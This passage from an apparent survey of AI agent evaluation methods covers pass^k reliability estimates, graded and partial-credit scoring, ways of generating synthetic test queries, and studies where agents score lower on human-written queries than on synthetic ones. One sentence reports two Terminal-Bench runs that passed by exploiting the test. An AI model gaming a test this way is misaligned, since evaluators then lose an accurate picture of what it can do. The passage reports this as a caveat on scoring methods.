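Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the observed rate instead gives 64%, which is slightly too high on average. The overestimate is largest with one run per query, because every observed rate is then 0 or 1 and the estimated pass^k equals the ordinary success rate for any k.

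The correct estimate can still be far off for a single query. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which pass^8 is estimated at 1/45, or 2.2%, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied. But if the agent's true success rate on the query is 80%, its pass^8 is 16.8%. The estimate is right only on average over many sets of ten runs. It is 0% with seven or fewer successes, 2.2% with eight, 20% with nine and 100% with ten. Pass^8 also describes eight attempts at the same request, whereas eight users would normally make different requests.

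Averaging over many queries smooths out these jumps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, running each task 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%, while Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs and had a pass^20 of 17.6%. The two models were 9 points apart in success rate but 30 points apart in pass^20, which matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

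According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development while accuracy improved steadily, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

With few queries, pass^k is just as sensitive to the choice of queries as the ordinary success rate. In Miller's example, the true pass^8 is 1/9, or 11%. With 40 queries and unlimited runs, its standard error is 3.4 points. That is smaller than the success rate's standard error of 4.6 points, but it is nearly a third of the true pass^8, while the success rate's standard error is less than a tenth of the true success rate.

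*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, runs each task three times and reports pass^3 for groups of tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash passed all three runs on 15 of 48 tasks in one group, or 31% (95% Wilson interval 20% to 45%). In another group, it passed all three runs on none of the 18 tasks. By the same reasoning as for perfect scores, its true pass^3 on tasks of that kind could be as high as 15%.

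Repeated runs can also show what kind of progress a model has made. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on the tasks from Li and colleagues' benchmark. On the 104 banking-support tasks, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, although it did worse on 28 of them. Across all the tasks, its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs did not change significantly. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes.

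### Scoring a run on a finer scale

An agent can work for hours and receive only a pass or a fail. Wang suggests that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each question will need to provide more information. Graded scores usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores with the same average. If graded scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, one run on each of 40 queries would have a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 for pass-or-fail scores with the same average.

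Dong and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail scoring discards much of the information that distinguishes the best agents. They analysed published runs from eight benchmarks, five of which recorded a quantity for each run, such as a contest score or how much the agent had sped up a program. Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same result to a program that just meets the target and one that is ten times faster.

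Their graded score is 0 for an invalid solution or one no better than a baseline, and 1 for a solution that matches a reference, such as an expert's. Between and beyond these points it is

log(result/baseline) / log(reference/baseline)

with a maximum of 3. If an expert doubled a program's speed, an agent that made it four times faster would score 2, and one that made it eight times faster would score 3. The logarithm makes the score independent of the unit of measurement, and the maximum prevents one spectacular result from dominating the average.

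They then sorted the top ten agents (or all seven for SWE-fficiency) into tiers, grouping agents that the test could not distinguish. More tiers mean a finer ranking. The "partial credit" column uses scoring that gives credit for results below the reference but no extra credit for exceeding it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with partial credit | Tiers with the graded score |
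|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 40 | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 154 | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 430 | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 74 | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 210 | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | – |

(METR's published results did not record how far a run exceeded the reference.)

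The strongest evidence that finer scoring can help comes from ALE-Bench. When the pass mark was the median human contestant's score, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten were indistinguishable. The graded score separated those ten into three tiers using the same runs. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every problem. On the other benchmarks, graded scoring added at most one tier, and on MLE-bench it produced one fewer. Graded scoring helps mainly when many runs exceed the pass mark and passing no longer distinguishes the leaders.

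Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity and then reduce it to a pass or fail. They ran four models three times on each task, 156 runs in all, for about $115. On one task, which asks for faster financial calculations, three models passed every time, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. Over all 13 tasks, the measured quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass or fail separated three. This advantage disappeared when they counted only passing runs, so the result is weak evidence that the measured quantities give a better overall ranking.

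Most agent tasks have no such quantity to measure. For example, a flight reservation either exists in the database or it doesn't. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks had a quantity to measure, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples of 20 to 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench.

### What partial credit can distort

For tasks without a natural quantity to measure, a benchmark can instead give credit for each condition that the agent meets, but the conditions then have to be weighted. The West Lake request in ChinaTravel comes with 25 general rules and two constraints specific to the request. If all 27 counted equally, an itinerary that breaks only the budget limit would score 26 out of 27, or 96%, even though the travellers couldn't afford it.

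*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reports both partial credit and full completion for 106 long office tasks, each divided into weighted checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available credit but completed only four tasks (3.8%). GPT-5.4 also completed four, with 37.0% of the credit, while GPT-5.5 earned 43.8% and completed only two (1.9%). These counts are too small to rank the models by completed tasks. Partial credit gives more information about how far the agents got, but a buyer who needs finished work can't assume that the model with more credit will finish more tasks.

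How a benchmark combines graded scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. On ALE-Bench, Dong and colleagues found that 5% of the problems would supply 79% of the total if they left out the logarithm. SWE-fficiency's official score, an average that weights failures heavily, put all seven models in one tier, while pass-or-fail scoring separated them into four. Graded scores can also reward cheating. Two runs in the Terminal-Bench experiment passed by exploiting the test, and both had unusually good measurements.

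Some benchmarks score runs on a fine scale and then apply a pass mark, which brings back an arbitrary cut-off. *Claw-Eval* (2026) calculates pass^3 this way, with a pass mark of 0.75 out of 1. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 changed the ranking of models only slightly (the new rankings had a correlation of about 0.9 with the original), but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74.

The conditions within a query are not independent evidence either. EverydayBench checks nearly 600 conditions across only 77 queries, and an agent that misunderstands a query may fail several of its conditions at once. Counting each condition as a separate test item would make the intervals too narrow, just as counting each repeated run separately does.

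## How are synthetic queries made, and what do they add?

A language model can write a thousand travel requests in minutes, but an evaluator can't use them until each one has a label. Most generators therefore start from something with a known answer, such as a list of constraints or a finished piece of work, and write the request last.

### Starting from constraints

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,225 requests, made in much the same way as ChinaTravel's synthetic ones. A program picked cities and dates at random, then added wishes according to the intended difficulty. An easy request had one traveller and a budget, while a hard one had a group and several further wishes, such as a cuisine, a type of room or no flights. GPT-4 then turned a list like "two people, three days, $1,400, Italian food, no flights" into a sentence.

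The list of constraints serves as the label, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the traveller wanted. But random constraints may be impossible to satisfy together. To rule this out, 20 graduate students wrote a plan that passed all the checks for every request, at an average of $0.80 per plan. The researchers then reviewed every request and plan. They also reset each budget based on what the planned trip would cost, since the original budget might have been too generous.

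*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to guarantee that each task has exactly one best solution. The program adds obstacles that an agent can discover only by searching, such as a museum that closes on the chosen day, and then alters the database until only one best solution remains. A model phrases the request, and experts revise the wording and check that the solution is reachable.

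This last check matters because the sentence may not match the constraints. If the model writes "around 2,000 yuan" for a strict limit of 2,000, a sensible plan costing 2,040 will fail. Sampling can also produce wishes that few people have, such as DeepPlanning's example of a shopper who wants to keep total spending above 4,500 yuan.

### Starting from a document

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from the past day's news. GPT-4.1 picks a fact from an article and writes a multiple-choice question about it, and a second call to the model filters out unclear ones. One question asked what share of GDP the UK would spend on defence, according to an announcement by Keir Starmer. The label, 2.5%, comes from the article. A day's set of 2,350 questions cost $4.21, or about 0.2 cents each.

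Four students judged 92% of a sample of 200 questions to be clear. Another four checked 25 answers each against the articles and found no errors. Even if those were 100 different answers, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. Any mistake in an article also becomes a mistake in the label.

*YourBench* (2025) presents a tool that does the same for any collection of documents. Seven sets of questions cost less than $15 in total. The tool requires the model to quote the passage that supports each answer, and a program discards the question if the quotation doesn't closely match the source. Even so, people who rated 2,000 of the questions judged only about 85% to be clear and answerable from the source.

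Both methods produce questions for plain language models, but *iAgentBench* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to agents that search the web. Its software picks a topic in the news, retrieves pages about it and groups the claims on those pages into themes. A model then writes a question that links two themes, such as which decision led to a later event. Three judge models check that the evidence supports the answer and that the question cannot be answered from one theme alone. Because models extract the claims, write the questions and judge them, a misreading they share can pass every check. Dammu and colleagues list such errors among the benchmark's limitations.

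### Chaining easy tasks into a hard one

Xie and colleagues used AgentSynth to generate over 6,000 computer tasks by building long tasks from short ones. A model receives a persona and a screenshot of a desktop, and proposes a task that takes a few clicks. An agent attempts the task, and a verifier model judges from screenshots whether it succeeded. If the agent completed only part of the task, another model rewrites the task to describe what the agent did. The next task continues from the resulting desktop. After six rounds, a model summarises all the steps as one request.

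In one example, the persona is a senior at Kentucky Wesleyan College. The first task is to search for the college's 2024 academic calendar. The final request is to find the date of the graduation ceremony, add it to the calendar app with a note about the gown, and set a reminder for the day before.

Each step was easy for the agent that could see the screen, but an agent that receives only the final request has to plan the whole sequence. When the researchers asked a model to write long tasks directly, the first agent could complete only 11% of the hardest ones, and those were fairly easy for other agents too. With chaining, generation succeeded 52% of the time at the highest difficulty, and a strong test agent completed only 14% of those tasks.

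A six-step chain costs about $0.60 in model fees and yields six tasks, one summarizing the first step, one the first two steps, and so on up to all six. Each task therefore costs about $0.10.

The recorded run shows that a task is feasible but doesn't provide a program for scoring other runs, so the verifier also scores them. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 88 of 100 sampled runs. In a separate test, it accepted 12% of runs that had narrowly missed the goal, for example by saving a file in the wrong folder. The best models in the first evaluation succeeded on about 4% of the hardest tasks, so verifier errors could account for much of that score.

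People also judged 91% of the sampled tasks to be feasible and realistic. Tasks can still contain errors. In the graduation example, the calendar application was open at March 2025, but the student asks for a reminder about a ceremony that took place ten months earlier, on May 3, 2024.

### Computing the answer in a simulator

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks for agents that manage computer networks. For planning tasks, a program picks operations and equipment at random and uses a template to word the query. A task might be to add a port to a switch and then count the switch's ports. The program runs its own code for these operations on a model of a data centre and uses the result as the label.

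For repair tasks, the program breaks a working network, perhaps by switching off a connection. A solution must exist because the network worked before. The agent succeeds if all the machines can reach one another again, whichever repair it chose.

The labels are correct if the simulator and the hand-written code for each operation are correct. Checking a few dozen pieces of code is far less work than checking thousands of queries, though one bug could make the label wrong for every query that uses the faulty code. Since the sentences come from templates, an extra query costs almost nothing to generate, but running an agent on 5,000 of them would cost $9,200 at the average price per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid.

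### Rewriting existing queries

An evaluator can also make a new query by editing one that already has a label. If the evaluator raises the budget in the West Lake request from 2,000 to 3,000 yuan, only one number in the label has to change. The new query keeps some of the original's realism because somebody wanted to visit the lake, but nobody asked for the trip with a 3,000-yuan budget.

Freer rewriting can change a question's answer without anyone noticing, so it needs more checking. *KLEAR* (2026) rewrites questions from existing Korean tests. Its generator produced 1,964 candidates, of which 287 passed automated checks and human review. Every annotator had to approve a question on all five criteria, and 35 of the 287 passed only after being revised in response to annotators' comments.

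### What 5,000 generated queries prove

Zhou and colleagues used NetArena to show how larger query sets can help compare agents. They first tested five agents, built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, on 100 planning queries and 150 queries for each of two kinds of repair. The agents' 95% confidence intervals overlapped widely. On the planning queries, more than half of one GPT-4o agent's interval overlapped with those of both Qwen agents.

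With 5,000 planning queries, the intervals no longer overlapped and that GPT-4o agent clearly performed best. This fits the standard error: for an agent that passes half its queries, the margin of error falls from 9.8 points each way with 100 queries to 1.4 points with 5,000. A paired comparison might have separated the agents with fewer queries. A larger set also revealed a difference in safety between the same GPT-4o agent and a Qwen agent. The two looked about equally safe on 150 repair tasks for a cloud application, but the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe on 2,000.

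The experiment proves that the winner is better at the queries NetArena generates, in the proportions it generates them. Network engineers may need a different mix. Suppose an agent completes 80% of counting tasks and 20% of tasks that add equipment. If the generator produces equal numbers of both, the agent will score 50%. If nine out of ten real requests are for additions, the agent will complete only 26% of real requests. Testing on 5,000 generated queries would estimate the 50% very precisely, but would not bring the estimate any closer to 26%.

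The simulator also differs from a real network. Real systems have missing measurements, mixed tools and hidden dependencies, so Zhou and colleagues don't claim that an agent that succeeds in NetArena is ready for deployment. The next section covers how much scores on synthetic and real queries differ.

### A thousand queries from ten templates

Each NetArena query is a new random draw from the generator, so the usual confidence interval is correct for a claim about how the agent performs on that generator's queries. The interval is too narrow for a claim about other kinds of network task, because the sample that matters is then the set of task types, which is small. The planning queries use 12 types of operation, and the routing faults fall into five categories.

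The loss of information is easy to calculate. Suppose n queries come from templates with m queries each. Let v be the variance of a single query's score, and ρ the correlation between the scores of two queries from the same template. Each query then varies together with m − 1 others, which gives

variance of the success rate = (v/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent queries would have a variance of v/n. The n queries are therefore worth only

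n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table shows this number for 1,000 queries.

| Templates | Queries per template | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 168 | 48 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 513 | 208 | 95 |
| 200 | 5 | 833 | 556 | 333 |

With 10 templates and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between queries from the same template, 1,000 queries are equivalent to 48 independent ones, about as many as a small hand-labelled benchmark contains. Generating 10,000 queries from the same templates would raise this only to 50, because the equivalent number can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, so adding templates helps much more than generating more queries from existing ones.

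The correlation can be high. In Qiu's test of a small mathematics model, 100 problems from 10 templates gave a less precise score than 30 independent problems would have.

Tasks can also depend on each other without sharing a template. AgentSynth's 6,000 tasks come from about 1,000 chains, and an agent that can't find the college's calendar will fail nearly every task in the chain that depends on it. Queries that a model writes freely may also resemble each other in wording and subject, but they have no template numbers, so an evaluator has to group them by similarity before calculating a clustered standard error.

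### Other reasons to generate queries

Sometimes authentic queries are unavailable. A team that hasn't launched its agent, for example, has no user requests to sample. A bank that can't give its customers' messages to an outside evaluator can still share invented customers with invented accounts. Rewriting real messages protects customers less, because names and other details may remain.

Generated queries can also cover rare or dangerous events, such as the faulty change to Meta's routers that took its services offline worldwide in October 2021. A network operator may have few such failures on record and can't let an experimental agent practise on a live network, but a simulator can produce these failures on demand.

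Another reason to make synthetic queries is that models may have been trained on a public benchmark and memorized its answers. OKBench avoids this by using each day's news. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes software that updates a set of questions about images in one to two hours for about $30. People checked a sample of the answers and found 96% correct.

Even when queries are fresh, a high score may reflect practice on the public generator that produced them. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 NetArena planning queries of mixed difficulty, and it then answered over 96% of queries correctly at every difficulty level. The model couldn't have memorised all the answers, but it had learned the kinds of task that the generator produces.

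### Generating queries to widen coverage or find failures

Some generators are designed for variety or difficulty rather than resemblance to users' requests. Keren and colleagues argue that people who write agent tasks start with a story and so keep testing the same few combinations of tools. Their method, TASTE, starts with the tools. It learns which sequences of tool calls are plausible, using a language model as the judge, and samples 2,000 sequences for each domain of τ²-bench. It sorts these into one group for each task the benchmark needs and takes the most central sequence from each group. A model then invents a customer and database records to fit the sequence. The label is the state of the database after the correct calls.

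The 278 tasks cost $725, or about $2.60 each. To check that a task is solvable, the software has an agent attempt it with a shuffled and incomplete list of the correct calls. The researchers tried this check on τ²-bench tasks that an earlier audit had left unchanged or corrected. Of the retail tasks that passed, 97% were valid, compared with about 90% before the check. The published figures imply that the check let through two of the nine invalid tasks. The researchers also read all 15 generated tasks that no agent had solved, and found no faults in them.

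TASTE then makes the tasks harder by having the customer be vague or give wrong information, and by adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. When Gemini 3 made these changes, success rates on airline and retail tasks fell by 36–55%; when GPT-5.2 made them, the rates fell by 16–37%. Keren and colleagues chose Gemini 3 because its tasks were harder. An agent's score on the benchmark therefore depends partly on how hard the designers wanted the tasks to be.

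Even without this step, the score would not estimate how often the agent succeeds for users. Each group of tool sequences supplies one task, so a routine refund counts as much as an unusual series of exchanges. An evaluator who knew how often users need each kind of sequence could weight the results accordingly, but the tool list doesn't contain that information.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PQR*, search directly for failures in a shopping assistant that answers questions about vacuum cleaners, nappies, sofas and televisions. Their software writes questions, has a model judge the assistant's answers and keeps the questions with the least helpful answers. It then rewrites those questions and revises the instructions for generating new ones.

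In one case, a simple question about a television's audio inputs became "How many audio inputs and can I use a 3.5mm cable?" After the question was rewritten further, with spelling mistakes added, the assistant gave the number of inputs but ignored the part about the cable. A developer can act on that failure without knowing how common it is.

The assistant gave unhelpful answers to 56% of the search's questions, compared with between 32% and 46% for four other search methods. The assistant was the same throughout, so these percentages measure how well each method finds failures. Lu and colleagues report no failure rate for real shoppers' questions.

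Such a search can make the failure rate look much higher than it is. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of real questions, and a program tries 20 variants of each question and keeps the one with the worst answer. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of failure, the program will find a failure for 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the questions. With 50 variants, it will find one for 92%.

PQR's search selects questions that the assistant answers badly, so the set is unrepresentative even though a shopper might well ask any one of them. Human raters gave the questions 2.50 out of 3 for realism, compared with 2.69 for real shoppers' questions. The set is also unfair for comparing agents, because it targets one agent's weaknesses. A rival may look better on it only because nobody searched for the rival's failures.

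## Do agents score the same on synthetic queries as on real ones?

When researchers have tested the same system on both synthetic and real queries, it has usually scored lower on the ones people wrote, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 30. However, researchers define real queries differently, and some of the gaps have causes other than who wrote the queries.

### One planner, four sets of travel requests

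ChinaTravel offers the most direct comparison for agents, because the database, the rules and the checker stay the same while the source of the requests changes. Shao and colleagues had a language model write the synthetic requests from random combinations of trip details and constraints. An easy request has one extra constraint, such as a type of restaurant, and a medium one has three to five. The researchers checked that the requests matched the details and constraints, and removed implausible trips, such as ten attractions in one day. They also used a search program to confirm that every request had at least one valid plan.

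Shao and colleagues collected the human requests later. More than 250 students answered a questionnaire for 1 yuan each, and 154 of their requests passed the checks. The team then paid a survey platform 6 yuan per valid request and collected another 1,000 between November 2024 and April 2025.

At those prices, the requests cost very little. Labelling them was the hard part, because annotators had to know both the constraint language and the database, and few people did. Shao and colleagues write that the high cost of authentic data limited the number of human queries. They plan to generate a wider variety of human-like queries by combining language models with real requests.

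The table shows how their planner, built on DeepSeek-V3, did on each set. In the last column, the planner received the correct constraints and didn't have to work them out from the sentence.

| Requests | Number | Passed | 95% interval | Passed with correct constraints supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, easy | 300 | 52.6% | 47–58% | 74.0% |
| Synthetic, medium | about 150 | 46.7% | 39–55% | 54.0% |
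| Human, first set | 154 | 37.0% | 30–45% | 45.4% |
| Human, later set | 1,000 | 23.3% | 21–26% | 31.6% |

(The intervals are Wilson's. The published percentages imply about 150 medium requests.)

The planner's pass rate was nearly 16 points lower on the first set of human requests than on the easy synthetic ones (95% interval 6 to 25 points). Some of that gap arises because people tend to ask for several things at once, so the medium synthetic requests are a fairer comparison. The gap between those and the first human set is about 10 points, with an interval from −1 to 21, so chance could explain it. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the later human set, where the pass rate was 23 points lower than on the medium synthetic requests (interval roughly 15 to 32 points).

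The gap also varies by model. With GPT-4o, the same planner passed 60.6% of the easy synthetic requests, 27.9% of the first human set and 11.3% of the later one, and lost its lead over the DeepSeek version. With DeepSeek-R1, the pass rate fell only 9 points from the easy set to the first human set. An evaluator therefore can't correct a synthetic score by subtracting a standard amount.

Shao and colleagues presented this work at the ICLR conference in 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. The scores are useful for comparing the sets of requests, but they are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

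### What makes the human requests harder

The planner first uses a language model to translate the request into constraint code. A syntax checker sends errors back for correction, for up to five rounds. A search program then builds the itinerary one activity at a time, backing up whenever it breaks a constraint and stopping after five minutes.

People's requests are harder to handle in the first stage because they combine constraints in new ways. The synthetic requests contain 15 types of constraint, while the 1,000 human requests contain 100, 85 of which are new. For example, a traveller might need to arrive in Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day. No slot covers that constraint, but it is easy to express by combining simpler concepts such as activity type, destination and time.

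Shao and colleagues compared the structure of the models' translations with that of the correct code. The structures matched 93% of the time when the models had seen them before, but only 12% of the time when they were new, which was 84% of the cases. The comparison relies on pattern matching, so it may reject equivalent code that is written differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

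Other wishes are only implied. A traveller who asks for local food wants Benbang cuisine in Shanghai and Beijing cuisine in Beijing. One who says their children can't eat spicy food is ruling out Sichuan restaurants. In the later human set, 78.4% of the constraint statements required such inference. When the researchers blanked out the names in the constraint code and asked models to fill them in, DeepSeek-V3 got 76% of the implied ones right and GPT-4o got 53%. The synthetic requests also contain some implied wishes, since the generator was instructed to vary its wording, but each one started from a value in the database.

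The last column of the table suggests that translation can't be the main reason for the gap between synthetic and human requests, although Shao and colleagues conclude that it is the main bottleneck. Supplying the correct constraints raised the planner's score by 21 points on the easy synthetic requests but by only about 8 points on each human set, so the gap grew. Even with a perfect translation, the planner failed on more than half of the first human set and two thirds of the later one.

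The search was a large part of the problem. Even with correct constraints, it produced a plan for 83% of the easy synthetic requests and 58% of the first human set. People may combine wishes in ways that fewer plans satisfy, which would make a valid plan harder to find within five minutes. Some human requests may have no valid plan at all, since Shao and colleagues describe checking for a solution only for the synthetic requests. That check could also have made the synthetic sets easier, because it kept only requests that a search program had already solved.

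### Two human sets that disagree

The planner's scores on the two human sets differ by 13.7 points, nearly as much as the gap between its scores on the easy synthetic requests and the first human set. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the two human sets were equally hard, a difference this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests (p < 0.001). The 95% interval for the difference is about 6 to 22 points.

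The sets differ in several ways that might affect the scores. Students wrote the first set in the autumn of 2024, after reading instructions that listed the constraints the agent could handle. The later requests came through a commercial survey platform over six months that included the Spring Festival, when much of China travels. Hangzhou was the destination in 6% of the first requests and 15% of the later ones, and Chengdu's share rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers also used the first set as validation data, which developers normally use to adjust a system, and kept the later set for testing. If they adjusted the planner after seeing its failures on the 154 requests, its score on them would be somewhat inflated.

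When the planner received the correct constraints, the two sets still differed by 13.8 points, so harder wording is probably not the main cause. The later requests seem harder to satisfy even with the correct constraints. But a larger share of impossible requests or faulty labels would have the same effect, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The first set alone gives a success rate of 37%, with an interval of 30% to 45%. The score on the next 1,000 human requests was well below that range. The interval accounts for the sampling error in drawing 154 requests from one source, but the second survey drew on a different source.

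### Templated requests and newer planners

TravelPlanner, whose requests GPT-4 wrote from lists of constraints, shows how quickly a benchmark with a fixed set of constraint types can become easy. Language models working alone passed about 4% of its requests. Within months, another team used a language model to extract the constraints and a solver to find a plan that met them. Shao and colleagues and *TripScore* (2025) both report that this method passed 97%. TravelPlanner has only five kinds of constraint, such as total budget and cuisine, in ten combinations. Only 5.4% of its constraint statements require the model to infer a name.

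The contrast with ChinaTravel's 37% is less informative because ChinaTravel also poses a much bigger planning problem. TTG, a solver-based planner, passed 91.7% of TravelPlanner's requests. It passed only 8.7% of ChinaTravel's easy synthetic requests, even with the correct constraints supplied, and 1.3% of ChinaTravel's first human set. Most of the drop therefore occurred between the two benchmarks' synthetic requests. The number of constraints grew too large for the solver because they had to cover every hour of the day and every pair of places.

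Better planning methods have since raised the scores on both kinds of request. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) splits a trip into parts, such as transport, hotels and meals, and plans them in parallel under a shared budget. Its planner passed 85.0% of ChinaTravel's easy requests, 77.8% of the medium ones and 68.8% of the first human set, so at least two thirds of those human requests have a valid plan.

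The new planner still scored about 16 points higher on the easy requests than on the human ones, almost the same gap as for the original planner. But the gap was now larger relative to the failure rate. The original planner failed on 47% of the easy requests and 63% of the human ones, while the new one failed on 15% and 31%. Someone who judged the new planner by the easy synthetic requests would expect about half the failure rate it had on the human ones.

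### How students ask for information

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) reports a larger gap in a simpler kind of system, a university chatbot. The chatbot answers questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. It searches the faculty's web pages and documents, then gives the results to a language model to write an answer. The researchers measured only the search, mainly with Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page is among the first five results.

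They used Google's NotebookLM to generate 1,851 questions from 165 pages and documents. To collect real questions, they asked enrolled students what they had recently needed to know, and 89 people supplied 322 questions. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. For example, one generated question asked what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while one student wrote only "Timetable?"

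Three versions of the search system had Hit@5 scores between 0.82 and 0.90 on the synthetic questions, but between 0.53 and 0.55 on the students' questions. The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the drop. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, the version that did best on synthetic questions never scored below 0.82.

The students' questions were also concentrated on far fewer pages than the synthetic ones. The academic calendar was the right source for a quarter of their answerable questions, and the top three sources covered 44%, compared with 15% in the synthetic set. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 0.545 on the students' questions, as high as the best real search. This comparison is a little unfair to the search systems, because the five pages were chosen with knowledge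 of the test questions. The same strategy would have scored only 0.233 on the synthetic questions.

Giving each topic its real share of the synthetic questions would not have been enough to correct the synthetic score, because scores were also lower on real questions in six of the seven largest topics that both sets covered. The exception was class schedules, where students' short questions easily matched the main schedule page, while the generator's were needlessly complicated.

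Even the lower score covers only the easier half of what students asked. Kucia and Gawlik calculated Hit@5 without the 157 questions, out of 322, that no single page or document could answer. Some of these needed live or personal information, and others were too vague. The best version found the right page for 90 of the remaining 165 questions, or 28% of all 322. The assistant should respond to the excluded questions by declining, asking what the student means or referring the student to a person. The synthetic questions can't test whether it does, because the generator wrote each one from a page that contains the answer.

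The study is an imperfect guide to real use. People filling in a survey may write less than they would to an assistant they expect to help them, which could exaggerate the difference in length. Respondents contributed between three and four questions each on average, so the answers are not fully independent and the published intervals are somewhat too narrow. The synthetic questions came from one tool with its default settings, and a generator told to write short questions about common problems might have come closer to the real ones.

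The chatbot is a question-answering system, not a multi-step agent. An agent might recover from some of these failures. It could respond to "Timetable?" by asking which course the student is taking, or by searching again with other words. But it could also misunderstand a short request and take several wrong actions. The study is good evidence that generated questions can differ greatly from people's, but it can't show how large the effect would be for an agent.

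### Valid questions can still be easier

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examines whether a language model can replace the people who write a benchmark. It uses two reading tests meant for language models rather than agents. DROP's questions involve counting and arithmetic, and CondaQA's test what follows from a negated statement. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new questions about the same kind of Wikipedia passages, following guidelines based on those given to the original writers.

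Getting usable results took several rounds of changes to the instructions. One of the researchers then judged about 89% of the generated DROP questions and 73% of the generated CondaQA questions valid. In a separate comparison, 16 language-technology researchers judged slightly more of the generated questions valid than of the originals. Someone building a test set who checked only validity would probably have accepted the generated questions.

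The researchers then gave both versions to five models. The DROP scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, and the CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
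| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP and by 0.4 to 14 points on CondaQA. These included models from companies other than OpenAI, so any advantage GPT-4-Turbo had on questions it generated itself would not fully explain the gap.

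Llama-3.3 was a partial exception on a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer a CondaQA question correctly for all four versions of a passage. It did this for 51% of the human-written sets of four and 36% of the generated ones. But judging by the percentages, there were only 43 human-written sets and 44 generated ones, so the reversal could easily be chance.

Gill and colleagues suggest that human writers are more creative and that the generated items follow the guidelines in simpler ways. But the setup also made higher scores on the generated questions more likely. The original DROP writers had to produce questions that an older model couldn't answer, and GPT-4-Turbo had no such requirement. The researchers also removed generated items that they considered invalid or on which human annotators disagreed. They didn't filter the originals in the same way, so any faulty questions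 left in the human version would lower its scores.

The human questions weren't real queries either, because the writers were paid to devise reading tests and didn't need the answers. The study therefore compares two ways of writing a benchmark. It shows that passing a validity check doesn't mean a generated set is as hard as the one it replaces.

### When a language model plays the user

Each request discussed so far arrives as a single message. *TripTailor* (2025), another travel benchmark, points out that real planning often takes several exchanges and starts with a less detailed request. In benchmarks such as τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. A person may have written the model's hidden instructions, but the agent sees only the messages the model writes.

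An agent's score can change depending on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's average success rate over three runs was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then replaced the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the tasks. They had run each retail task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate on the chosen tasks was 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

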